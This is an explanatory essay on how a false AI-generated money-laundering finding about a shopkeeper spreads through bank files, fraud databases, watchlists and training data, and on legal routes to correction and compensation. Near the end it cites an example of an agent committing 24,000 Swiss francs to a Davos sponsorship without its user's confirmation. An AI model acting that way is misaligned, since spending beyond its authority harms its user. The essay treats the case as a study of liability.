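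| | Innocent people | Launderers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 999 | 729 |
| Appeals | 500 | 182 |
| Accounts restored | 400 | 9 |

The bank restores accounts to about 44 innocent people for each launderer it reinstates. When it loosened its monitoring rules instead, it spared only four or five innocent people for each extra launderer who kept an account. The appeal does better because the reviewer learns something new about each person. At eight hours per case, the 682 appeals would keep about three full-time reviewers busy, which a bank with a million customers can afford.

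These figures depend on the reviewer being hard to fool. If forged documents persuaded the reviewer in half of the launderers' cases, the bank would restore 91 launderers, and the ratio would fall to about four to one. The reviewer should therefore confirm documents with whoever issued them, and the bank might keep limits on transfers abroad for a few months after a successful appeal. The bank can also refuse a second appeal that offers no new evidence.

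A fast appeal can also do harm. If a bank releases stolen money within four hours and the customer turns out to be a money mule, the victim may never get it back. Holding only the suspected sum deals with most of this risk, because the bank can keep that money for a week while the customer uses the rest. The shopkeeper's appeal could then take its two weeks without forcing her shop to close.

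## Correcting the records that other firms already hold

Suppose the shopkeeper wins her appeal. Bank A accepts that the three senders are her brothers, reopens her account and apologises. She no longer wants to depend on one bank, so she reapplies to bank B. Its software refuses her again, because the fraud marker is still in the database and nobody told bank B about the appeal.

Bank A has reversed its decision, but its mistake had already led to other records, some at firms the customer has never dealt with. Suppose bank B rents its account-opening software from a vendor that also sells a watchlist of applicants its clients have refused, and bank A trains its next monitoring model on old cases.

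| Record | What it contains | Who can change it | What happens if bank A only removes the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's case file | A finding of unlicensed currency exchange | Bank A | The next alert about her brings up the old finding |
| Suspicion report | Bank A's suspicion | Bank A can send a follow-up, but the authority holds the original | The report stays as it was |
| Bank B's list of refused applicants | A refusal because of a marker | Bank B | Bank B still treats her as a past fraud risk |
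| Vendor's watchlist | A client's refusal for fraud risk | The vendor | Other clients of the vendor may refuse her |
| Training data | Her transfers, labelled as suspicious | Bank A | The next model learns from the mistake |

Bank B's entry is accurate, because there was a marker and bank B did refuse her. The vendor's entry is accurate for the same reason. Both firms could therefore check their records, find no error and leave them alone, even though both records depend on an accusation that bank A has dropped.

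Most commercial watchlists draw on sanctions lists, court records and news reports, and these can go out of date too. In 2017 Thomson Reuters apologised to Finsbury Park Mosque in London and paid it damages because its World-Check database had listed the mosque under terrorism. The entry relied on events from before 2005, when different people ran the mosque. HSBC had closed the mosque's account in 2014.

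*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from chains of AI systems. Recourse stops the harm, repair returns the person to their earlier position, reparation compensates them, and prevention keeps the harm from happening. The paper uses "recourse" to cover more than changing one's own circumstances, so "stopping the harm" is clearer here. In the shopkeeper's case, bank B would stop the harm by ignoring the marker, and the firms would repair it by correcting their records and deciding her application again.

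A remedy also has to be technically and legally possible, and the necessary parties must agree to it unless someone can compel them. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital whose software for predicting sepsis gets worse after another company updates its speech-to-text model. The updated model mistranscribes some medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. Buying different sepsis software may not help, because the replacement may rely on the same faulty transcripts. The shopkeeper has the same problem if she tries a third bank that checks the same database.

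### What a Cifas marker requires

Cifas has nearly 800 members, including banks, insurers, retailers and telecoms companies. Its *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year. This total is not a count of accused people, since 54% of the cases were identity fraud and members also file victims' details to protect them. The 106,000 cases of misused accounts and other facilities, up 43% in a year, are probably a better guide to markers like the shopkeeper's.

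Cifas's *National Fraud Database Principles* require a member filing a case to have reasonable grounds and clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. The conduct must also fit one of Cifas's case types, and the member must have refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of fraud, with exceptions such as when it is obliged to provide the product.

A member must file a marker against everyone involved who meets this standard. So once bank A believed the triage summary, it would have thought it had to file one against her. But the same standard helps her after the appeal, because bank A can't consistently reopen her account on the ground that she is innocent and keep a marker that implies she is guilty.

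The Financial Ombudsman Service reads the standard as requiring evidence of deliberate fraud, so a bank should not file a marker against someone who acted unwittingly (*DRN-6276164*, a case about TSB). That decision also quotes a requirement that the member could confidently report the conduct to the police, but according to *DRN-5681712*, the current rules no longer mention the police in this section.

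A marker can stay in the database for up to six years. It won't appear on the shopkeeper's credit report, because the only Cifas markers shown there are victim markers, which last 13 months. She has to ask Cifas for her data, which is free, and supply two proofs of identity. One must be a bank statement or utility bill from the last three months, so she may need the utility bill.

Bank B also broke the database's rules. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* says that a member that finds a record "must not simply reject an application" and has to investigate further. But that check is meant to confirm that the personal details on the application are correct. Hers are, so bank B could follow this rule and still refuse her without asking whether she had exchanged any currency.

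To dispute the marker, she must first complain to bank A. Cifas says the bank can take up to eight weeks to respond, but the Financial Ombudsman Service's guidance for firms, *Fraud markers*, gives them 15 working days, or 35 days if they explain the delay. If bank A rejects her complaint, Cifas will review whether the bank followed the right procedures, usually within a month, but it cannot recommend compensation. She can then go to the ombudsman, who can hear a complaint about bank A but not about Cifas.

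The evidence the ombudsman requests would suit her case. A bank must normally supply account statements for the disputed period and the six months before it, and recordings of any calls in which it questioned the customer. The statements would presumably show the reference "Mum and Dad", and bank A would have no recordings to send because it never asked her anything.

### Three ombudsman decisions

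The same ombudsman decided three recent disputes about markers, with quite different results. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5904193*, HSBC rejected Mr H's account application in September 2023. The addresses he gave did not match his credit record, and HSBC filed a marker a few days later. It believed he had hidden old addresses to improve his chances, and noted that he had left out his middle name and applied many times before.

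Mr H replied that he had typed July 2020 instead of July 2023 as the date he moved in. The form therefore did not require any earlier addresses. He also described mental health problems that affected how he handled information. The ombudsman accepted this explanation, partly because Mr H had given HSBC his earlier addresses in at least three other applications that year. Mr H would also have expected the bank to check his credit record, so hiding the addresses made little sense.

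HSBC had to remove the marker after more than two years. Mr H received no compensation, because the ombudsman did not want to reward him for an error he admitted making. The decision included no instructions about any other firm that had relied on the marker.

In the second case, a bank relied on reports from other banks. In Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5680178*, Mr W lost his main bank account in March 2025 and then discovered a marker that Virgin Money had filed in 2021. He said he had never opened an account there. Virgin Money had received four reports from other banks that customers had been scammed into sending money to the account. Someone had moved the money on at once, leaving 6p.

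Mr W had some evidence that a criminal had used his identity. Another bank had questioned him at about the same time over large payments into his account there, and he had said he knew nothing about them and thought he had been hacked. But Virgin Money had sent the card and PIN to his home address. The payments at the other bank were consistent with either explanation, since both a money mule and someone who had stolen his details might use two accounts.

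Virgin Money apparently never asked him about the money. The ombudsman said it should have, but she let the marker stand because she thought he would have given the same answer he gave the other bank, and Virgin Money would still have filed it. This may be the right result, but she treated the question as if it could only have produced a denial. Virgin Money could have followed up his answer in 2021, while the records were fresh, for example by checking which phone had opened the account.

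Other firms have also filed markers based on information from another firm. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650* describes a marker that Santander filed because details in a loan application matched earlier fraudulent applications elsewhere. In the Service's *DRN-5546403*, Audi's lending business twice checked a customer's figures with his bank and filed a marker without speaking to him.

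In the third decision, Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5574264*, Cynergy Bank rejected two applications from Mr M and later filed a marker against him by mistake. It removed the marker after two months and apologised, but refused to compensate him. The ombudsman agreed with the refusal because another firm's marker was on his record from 1 August 2024 until January 2025, and she was not convinced that a second one had made things any worse.

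This resembles the earlier example of the bad summary and the mistaken fraud conviction, either of which was enough to close the account. Removing only one of the two markers, whether Cynergy's or the other, would not have helped Mr M. If each firm may refuse to pay compensation by pointing to the other's marker, a person with two false markers could receive nothing for the months when they overlapped. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4886238*, Zopa had to remove its own marker, but the possibility that there were others counted against compensation.

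A customer can also be removed from one fraud database but remain in another. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5827642* concerns a Santander customer whose Cifas marker was gone, probably after a review by Cifas. National Hunter, a separate fraud database, still listed him as having paid in a false instrument, such as a forged cheque. The ombudsman understood that this entry would last six years and thought it might explain his trouble with other banks.

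### The duty to correct and to tell others

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, expects organisations to answer such requests within a month. The shopkeeper may need to use the right to add a statement with bank B. The bank did refuse her, but she can ask it to record that the refusal was based on a marker that bank A has withdrawn.

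She could also ask for a restriction under Article 18 while a firm checks whether its data are accurate. This would stop most uses of the marker. However, a firm may still use restricted data to protect another person's rights, and Cifas or its members might argue that fraud prevention qualifies.

Article 19 requires a firm that corrects, erases or restricts personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The firm must also name those recipients if the person concerned asks. Britain's *Article 19 Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data* has the same wording. In the CJEU's *Österreichische Post (Information regarding the recipients of personal data)* (2023), a man had asked Austria's main postal operator who had received his data, and it described only types of organisation. The court held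 that people are entitled to know the recipients' identities, unless the firm can't yet identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive.

These duties leave at least three gaps when applied to a chain. First, bank A might say that it reopened the account as a gesture of goodwill and corrected nothing, so it has nothing to report. Second, even if bank A notifies Cifas and Cifas notifies bank B, the vendor is still not told, because bank B gave it accurate information about a refusal, which leaves nothing to correct. Third, Article 19 requires a firm to pass on a correction but does not require the recipient to reconsider its earlier decisions.

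If the shopkeeper had to trace the copies herself, she would have to make four requests in turn. Bank A would name Cifas, Cifas would name bank B, bank B would name the vendor, and the vendor would name its other clients. If each took a month to answer, she would need four months to finish the list.

A Belgian case about telephone directories offers a better model. A customer of the telecoms company Telenet asked Proximus, which published directories, to stop listing his details. Proximus updated its database, but Telenet then sent it a new customer list that overwrote the change. In *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Proximus had to tell both the company that had supplied the data and the directories it had passed the data to about his request. Those firms then had to tell any others they had sent the data to, so the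 customer needed to contact only one firm.

The case concerned someone withdrawing consent to publish correct data, which the judges distinguished from correcting an error. But they based the duty to inform others partly on general rules requiring firms to prevent unlawful processing, and those rules also cover accusations. The right to contact just one firm is harder to extend to Cifas markers, because it depended on all the directories relying on the same consent, and Cifas members don't rely on consent to share markers.

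The CJEU has also ruled that private credit agencies may not keep records of a person's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does, which helps people challenge old copies. A watchlist vendor that kept a copy of a public record after its deletion date would have a similar problem, although a fraud marker is not a public record.

### Disputing a record in the United States

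The US Fair Credit Reporting Act has firmer deadlines. It covers consumer reporting agencies, including ChexSystems, whose database banks consult about applicants' past accounts. Credit Plainly's *ChexSystems Report Errors* recommends disputing an error with both ChexSystems and the bank that reported it. It also warns that a clean report from one of the main credit bureaus doesn't mean the ChexSystems record is clean.

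| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The agency tells the bank that supplied the information | 5 business days after receiving the dispute |
| The agency finishes its investigation | 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more relevant information during that time |
| The agency tells the person the result | 5 business days after it finishes |
| The agency tells the person if it restores a deleted item | 5 business days after restoring it |

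The agency must delete or correct anything it finds inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. It may restore a deleted item only if the bank certifies that it is complete and accurate. That rule would have prevented the failure at Proximus, where an ordinary data feed undid the correction.

But the bank that made the mistake also does much of the checking. Bank A could find the triage summary in its case file and confirm that it had reported the finding correctly. After a deletion, the agency has to notify earlier recipients only if the person asks, and generally only those that received the report in the last six months, or the last two years if it was for employment. A bank that refused the person does not have to reconsider its decision. The law might not cover the shopkeeper at all when she applies for a business account, since it mainly concerns reports about people as consumers.

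### A correction that follows the error

The European, British and American rules each provide part of a workable procedure. Bank A should run it, because it made the original finding:

1. List the recipients. Bank A starts with every firm and internal system to which it sent the finding, and each recipient adds those to which it passed the information. This should be quick if the firms kept handover records.
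2. Send a signed withdrawal notice to everyone on the list.
3. Correct the records, then rerun every decision that depended on them.
4. Confirm the result to the person, naming each firm, what it changed and whether it made a new decision.

The notice can be short:

> Bank A withdraws the marker with the case number below. Do not rely on it, or on any record you derived from it. Please correct your records and send this notice to every firm you passed the information to. Keep the case number so that your systems reject the marker if it arrives again. If you refused or closed an account because of the marker, make that decision again without it. Tell us within ten working days what you changed.

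A digital signature lets the recipient's software check that bank A sent the notice. Without it, a fraudster could clear a genuine marker by forging a notice. The notice does not repeat the accusation or mention a suspicion report, so it doesn't spread either further. Bank A would deal with the authority separately, and might have to leave this out of its confirmation to the shopkeeper.

Bank B should keep only the case number and the fact that the marker was withdrawn. If it erased every trace of the marker, it could not recognise an old copy that arrived the following month. It should hide both the number and the withdrawal from staff and software that make decisions about customers.

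The vendor should correct its watchlist before bank B reruns her application. Otherwise, the software may find an entry based on bank B's own first refusal and reject her again. The rerun then gives her a decision that does not rely on the false marker, though bank B might still refuse her for an unrelated reason. The ombudsman doesn't generally order banks to accept applicants, as Mr M's case shows.

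Agreement is the harder of the two conditions that Hopkins and colleagues set, because all of this is technically fairly simple. Cifas could require its members to follow the procedure. The vendor has no contract with bank A or the shopkeeper, so bank B would have to add the same requirement to its own contract with the vendor. Notices that software can read are cheap to process, though firms may object to the cost. Without such notices, every person with a false marker would have to write to each firm in turn.

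### What a trained model keeps

Bank A can correct the shopkeeper's case file in a few minutes, but the correction will not change a model already trained on the old version. Hopkins and colleagues warn that the speech-to-text errors in their hospital example could eventually enter training data in the same way. If that happened at Bank A, a new monitoring model would learn to flag families like the shopkeeper's as suspicious.

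Suppose its training data contain 600 customers whose relatives pool money to send abroad. The bank labelled 400 of them suspicious, but 380 of those labels are wrong because the triage agent never read payment references. A simple model that learns the share of suspicious cases would estimate the risk for such a family like this:

| Change to the training data | Suspicious cases | Estimated risk |
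|---|---|---|
| None | 400 of 600 | 66.7% |
| Correct the shopkeeper's label | 399 of 600 | 66.5% |
| Delete all 380 wrongly labelled cases | 20 of 220 | 9.1% |
| Correct all 380 labels | 20 of 600 | 3.3% |

Correcting one person's label makes almost no difference, so her successful appeal would do little for the next family unless the bank also found the other 379. Correcting the labels works better than deleting the cases, because deletion removes innocent families from the training examples. For training data, the right to correction may therefore be more useful than the right to erasure.

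The bank then has to retrain the model, which is routine for a fairly small risk model. If the bank starts from scratch, the new version will contain nothing from the wrong labels. Large models cost much more to retrain. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that removing a record means retraining only one model. This works well for a single deletion, but 380 mistakes would probably be spread across every part, and the bank would have to retrain all the models.

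Other methods adjust a trained model to make it forget something, but it is hard to be sure they have worked. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several on language models. When they trained the models again on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, the models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the others. A bank that relies on such a method shouldn't promise a customer that a language model has forgotten her.

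Mistakes are much easier to correct when a model only looks the information up than when it was trained on it. An agent that searches old case notes stops finding a false accusation once the bank corrects the notes and any copies in its search index. Banks that want to be able to correct mistakes therefore have good reason to keep facts about named customers in a database and out of language models' training data.

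Retraining also can't undo the decisions the old model made, which the bank has to rerun separately. If another firm trained its own model on the old one's outputs, correcting bank A's data won't change that firm's model. Hopkins and colleagues point out that such outputs can't be traced back to particular real-world examples, so nobody could tell which came from the shopkeeper's case.

Bank A could avoid much of this by keeping account closures out of its training data until the time for an appeal has passed. It could label the closures it then adds as decisions by the bank instead of proven crimes. The new model would be a few months behind on the latest laundering methods, but the bank could reduce that delay by adding confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only the cases based on its own suspicion.

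## Who pays for the harm

Suppose every firm has now corrected its records and bank B has accepted the shopkeeper as a customer. She spent four months without an account, unable to take card payments or pay most of her suppliers, and lost £2,500 of profit each month. The ombudsman can award compensation, though often too little to cover lost trade, so she may have to sue for the £10,000. There are five main legal routes.

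| Route | Whom she can sue | What she must prove | Losses that count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Bank A | The bank broke a term of the account | Profit lost because of the breach | The bank can usually close an account if it gives notice |
| Negligence | Bank A, perhaps the vendor | A duty of care, carelessness and resulting loss | Lost profit, in limited situations | Strangers rarely owe each other a duty to prevent purely financial loss |
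| Data protection | Any firm that controlled the data | A breach of the rules that caused damage | Lost profit and distress | It protects people, so a company can't claim |
| US credit-reporting law | The database, sometimes the bank that supplied the entry | Poor procedures or a poor investigation | Actual losses, or a fixed sum for wilful breaches | Federal courts require a concrete injury |
| Product liability | The maker of the software | A defect that caused damage | Injury, and damage to private property or data | Lost income alone doesn't count |

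Her contract is only with bank A, which promised her two months' notice but did not promise that its decisions about her would be correct. If bank A closed the account overnight, she could claim roughly £5,000 for her losses in the first two months, but nothing for later losses, because the bank could lawfully have closed the account by then. If it gave proper notice, she would probably get nothing, however bad its reasons were.

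A negligence claim looks more promising, because a careful bank would have read the payment references. English banks have a duty to handle customers' accounts with reasonable care. But a bank's suspicion of money laundering overrides that duty, as one very expensive case shows.

### Suspicion reports and Shah v HSBC

Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, banked with HSBC's private bank in London. In September 2006 he asked it to send $28.8 million to his bank in Geneva. HSBC suspected that the money came from crime, reported this to the authorities, and waited 11 days for their consent to the transfer. Meanwhile, Shah asked the bank to pay $7,282.50 to a former employee in Zimbabwe. HSBC held that payment too and would tell him only that it was complying with its legal obligations.

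The unpaid man told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. According to Shah, the authorities there froze and later seized his investments, which cost him more than $300 million. He and his wife sued HSBC for the loss. By the trial, both sides accepted that the money in the accounts did not come from crime.

In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2009), the High Court rejected most of the Shahs' claim against the bank before trial. The judge held that a bank employee's suspicion must be genuine but doesn't need reasonable grounds. The employee must think there is a more than fanciful possibility that the money is criminal. The Shahs argued that HSBC had been careless in gathering the facts, but the judge saw this as another way of asking whether the suspicion was reasonable. He thought it would be unfair to hold a bank liable for doing "what the law forces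 him to do".

The Court of Appeal later let the case go to trial so that HSBC would have to prove its suspicion. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the High Court found that the officer who sent the reports had genuinely suspected money laundering. He worked for a different HSBC company and nobody could produce a document appointing him, but the judge accepted that he did the job in practice. The judge also held that every such contract contains an unwritten term allowing the bank to refuse a payment it suspects until the authorities consent or the time limits expire. *Suspicious Minds* (2012), a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, confirms that the court dismissed the whole claim.

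HSBC also held two later transfers, of $8.9 million and about £458,000. The bank had no separate suspicion about this money. Its reporting officer testified that the bank delayed the transfers solely because of its first two reports.

In 2015 Parliament expressly protected British banks from civil liability for reporting a possible crime in good faith. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act protects banks from liability for making such a report and for not telling the customer, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. These protections have a sensible purpose, since a bank that could be sued over every mistaken report would send fewer useful ones.

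In an earlier case involving a company called Squirrell, the judge acknowledged that an innocent customer might suffer "severe damage for which it will not be compensated". He thought this could be a grave injustice, but one that Parliament had chosen to allow.

Shah probably defeats any claim the shopkeeper brings over the report itself, but it is a weaker defence to her claim about the closure and the marker. The law compels a bank to report its suspicion and hold the payment, but it generally doesn't require the bank to put a customer on a fraud database. The courts also accepted the burden on customers partly because it was short, whereas a Cifas marker can last six years. In 2006, the authorities had seven working days to refuse consent and could then block a payment for another 31 days.

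In the High Court in 2009, the Shahs also argued that a suspicion generated automatically by a computer program would not count. The judge said this "may well be correct" if no human held the suspicion, but thought that unrealistic because people would inevitably be involved. The remark matters more now, because an officer who approves hundreds of AI-drafted reports a day without reading the evidence may not have formed a suspicion about any of the customers. A court could then find that the bank had no protection. This argument would not help the shopkeeper, since three people at bank A read the summary and believed it.

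### The marker as a bad reference

A negligence claim over the marker may still succeed, because the marker is much like a bad reference from an employer. In 1994 the House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care when writing a reference, even if the only harm is financial.

Richard Durkin, the claimant in a Scottish case, bought a laptop on credit in 1998, returned it, and told the lender, HFC Bank, that he had cancelled the loan. HFC reported him to credit agencies as a defaulter anyway. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court held that the bank should have investigated his claim first. He received £8,000 for the damage to his credit, far less than he had originally sought.

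The shopkeeper could argue that bank A should likewise have asked about the payments before it filed the marker. A court would have to extend the ruling slightly to help her, because Durkin had already told his lender why it was wrong, and nobody gave her that chance. The extension would be fair, since a bank should not be better off because it never asked.

Her claim against the vendor is weaker. The vendor sold software to bank A, never dealt with her and made her no promises. English courts usually require a defendant to have had some direct responsibility towards the claimant before they award damages for purely financial losses, and she would struggle to show that the vendor had any towards her.

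### Data protection claims

In Europe and Britain, data protection law is probably her best route to compensation. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for material and non-material damage, which includes lost profit and distress. She could argue that bank A broke its duty to keep accurate data when it recorded that she had exchanged currency for other people. Bank A might reply that its file accurately records what its staff believed. That defence is reasonable for an internal note but weak for a marker that other firms read as a finding of fraud.

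In 2023 the CJEU ruled on such a claim from a man who wanted €1,000 because Austria's postal operator had inferred that he favoured a far-right party. The court held that a claimant must show actual damage, however minor, and not just a breach of the rules. In another ruling that year, it held that the firm is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise, and that compensation should cover the damage without punishing the firm.

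Article 82 also suits a chain, because when several firms are involved in the same processing and each is responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. The firm that pays can then recover the others' shares. The vendor may escape a direct claim, though, if it only processed data on bank A's instructions, because it would then be liable only if it broke the GDPR's specific rules for data processors or ignored the bank's instructions. Bank B's refusal might also count as separate processing, with separate damage.

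The shopkeeper still has to prove that the false record caused her loss. Her case would also be much harder if she ran the grocery through a limited company. The company would have lost the profit, but the personal data would be hers, and she could claim only for her own losses.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

American credit-reporting law offers fixed sums to people whose losses are hard to measure. The U.S. Supreme Court restricted who can claim these sums in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

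In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. The couple chose a car and agreed on a price, and the dealer ran a credit check. The report, from TransUnion, one of the three largest American credit agencies, included a warning that Ramirez's name matched one on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman told him that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car. His wife had to buy it in her own name.

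The match had come from an extra service TransUnion sold to businesses. Another company's software compared the customer's first and last names with those on the Treasury's list, and TransUnion added a warning to the credit report if both were the same. The software did not compare birth dates or anything else. The error passed through a vendor's software, a credit agency and a car dealer, and none of them checked whether he was the man on the list.

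Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The first letter did not mention the warning. A second letter told him about the possible match but left out the legally required summary of his rights. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a holiday in Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the warning.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. Someone harmed by a wilful breach can claim either actual damages or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and everyone else who had received a letter like his second one between 1 January and 26 July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, for a total of more than $60 million. An appeals court cut this to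 about $40 million.

Before the trial, the two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during those seven months. The other 6,332 had the same false warning in their files, but no business received it in that period. This difference decided the case, because American federal courts can hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury, even if Congress has given that person a right to sue.

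The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the 1,853 had such an injury, because sending a false accusation to a business closely resembles defamation. The majority compared the warning about the other 6,332 to an insulting letter that its author never sends. They argued that TransUnion might have sent the warning later. The majority accepted that a serious risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent it, but not damages for harm that never happened. Only Ramirez could sue over the letters themselves.

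Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the main dissent, which the three liberal justices joined. He called TransUnion's conduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*). The jury had found that TransUnion violated the rights of all 8,185 people, and Congress had given each of them a right to sue.

The majority's distinction makes some sense for compensation, since an unread warning doesn't stop anyone from buying a car. But it is a poor way to make agencies careful, because TransUnion made the same mistake about all 8,185 people, and their right to sue depended on whether they had applied for credit that year.

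The two sides settled for $9 million in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California expected each person to receive more than $2,200 after legal fees and other costs (*Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, 2022). This was a good result for such a case. The judge cited a survey in which the average settlement was $34.59 per person.

The settlement also gave the other 6,332 people a chance to show that a business had received their warning during those months. Only 305 filed a claim, and the administrator accepted 147. Most of the rest presumably had nothing to claim, but it is also hard to prove that a company saw a particular report ten years earlier.

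If the Act covered her application, the shopkeeper could show that bank B received the marker and refused her because of it. The ruling would be a much bigger obstacle for someone whose false case file has stayed inside bank A. That person would probably have to wait until the bank used the file against them or sent it to someone else.

She would also find it easier to sue the database's operator than bank A. Under the Act, a consumer can sue the firm that supplied the information only if that firm mishandled a dispute the agency had passed on to it.

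### Product liability and a withdrawn proposal

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive may make it easier for an injured person to claim compensation from the vendor. It applies to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

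Unfortunately, the directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to a person's mental health
- damage to property, except property used only for business
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

Lost profit from a closed account is not on the list, and under the directive's preamble, purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination can't by themselves support a claim. If the shopkeeper can't pay the shop's electricity bill and food spoils, that loss doesn't count either, because the food is business property.

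She could claim only if the closure made her ill with diagnosed depression, and then only for the financial losses that resulted from the illness, such as income from days when she was too unwell to work. She could not claim for days when she was healthy but had no account for her takings. British law has kept its own older rules on defective products, which also exclude purely financial losses.

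The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have been more useful for this kind of loss. It would have helped people bring claims that national law already allowed for harm caused by someone's fault, including financial harm where that law covered it. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

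Because the proposal was withdrawn, people with financial losses must rely on each country's ordinary rules of evidence. The strongest new tools for proving what an AI system did now mainly help people with injuries or damaged property, and do much less for those who lost an account. Even the proposal would have given the shopkeeper only limited help. A system that only looks for money laundering probably isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule probably would not have applied to the triage agent. A court could have presumed the link between fault and output only if it found that link excessively difficult to prove.

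### Dividing a loss of £10,000

Suppose a court resolves these difficulties and holds the vendor responsible for 60% of the loss because its agent never queried the payment references, and bank A for 40% because its staff accepted the summary without checking it. How much the shopkeeper receives then depends on the rule for dividing the loss and on whether the vendor can pay.

| Rule | If the vendor can pay | If the vendor is insolvent |
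|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | She recovers £10,000 from bank A, which pursues the vendor for £6,000 | She recovers £10,000 from bank A, which bears the whole loss |
| Separate shares | She recovers £4,000 from bank A and £6,000 from the vendor | She recovers £4,000 from bank A |

Joint and several liability lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. She doesn't have to know how the blame is divided, because the firms can argue about that between themselves. If each firm is liable only for its own share, she must pursue both, and if the vendor is insolvent she bears £6,000 of a loss she did nothing to cause.

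Bank A could fairly complain about paying £10,000 when it caused only 40% of the harm. But someone has to bear the loss from the vendor's insolvency, and bank A chose the vendor. It could have checked the vendor's finances, required it to buy insurance, or picked another supplier, while the shopkeeper didn't know the vendor existed. The complaint would be stronger from a firm that caused only 5% of the harm and had no say in who else was in the chain, so a court or legislature might reasonably limit that firm's liability.

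Even if the vendor is solvent, bank A might not recover the £6,000. In England, a firm that has compensated an injured person can generally claim a contribution only from someone who was also liable to that person. If the vendor owed the shopkeeper no duty, bank A must rely on its own contract with the vendor, and software suppliers often cap their liability in such contracts. If the cap were £1,000, bank A would bear £9,000 of the loss.

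That gives the bank a strong reason to negotiate a better contract and to test the agent before using it. Separate shares would be especially bad for her, because if the vendor owes her nothing, she could lose the £6,000 even when the vendor is rich.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The 60/40 split is invented, and no court has an established method for calculating such a split when an AI agent chose its own steps. Legal scholars have proposed several approaches, which differ in where they place responsibility. Most were not written with bank customers in mind.

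Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look at how the person and the agent were working together when things went wrong. If the person controls each step and uses the AI as a plain tool, the ordinary rules about defective products and missing warnings apply. The two may instead collaborate, with the person setting a goal and letting the agent choose the means, or the agent giving advice that the person carries out. If the agent drifts from the goal and pursues something nobody asked for, Yao would hold its developer strictly liable.

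In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had chosen the goal but not the means, so Yao would look first at whoever let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, unless the user had knowingly given it that authority.

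The shopkeeper's case involves both kinds of collaboration. Bank A told the agent to investigate an alert, the agent chose which records to read, and an analyst then acted on its advice. A professional who relies on advice has to question it, but Yao would shift blame to the developer if the system hid what the professional needed to know. The vendor's share should therefore be larger if the summary concealed that the agent had not read the payment references, but bank A's share should be larger if the summary disclosed the gap and the analyst ignored it.

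This is a sensible way to divide the blame between the two firms, but it may not give the shopkeeper a claim against the vendor. The law on misleading advice mainly protects whoever relied on the advice, and here that was bank A, because the shopkeeper never saw the summary. Strict product liability may also not help her, since it usually excludes purely financial loss in the United States too.

Yao would also require agents to get confirmation before any act that affects a third party or has legal consequences, including filing a fraud marker. But a member of bank A's staff did confirm the marker, relying on the same bad summary.

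Yao's rule about records would help her more. Whoever controls the logging must record prompts, tool use and approvals in a log that nobody can secretly alter. If the record is missing or self-serving, a court could assume that the missing part would have hurt that firm's case. Bank A would then gain nothing by discarding the agent's queries. California's AB 316 already prevents a firm that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by saying that the system acted autonomously.

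Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, look more closely at the system itself. They want courts to use three observable features as evidence of what the people behind it intended and how careful they were:

- what goal the system pursues, as a stand-in for intent
- what it predicts, as a stand-in for foresight
- what safety measures it has, as a stand-in for reasonable care

The AI does not become a legal person, and only people and companies can be liable. To divide the blame, Mukherjee and Chang then place these features in a map of who influenced whom, from the developer to the firm that uses the system.

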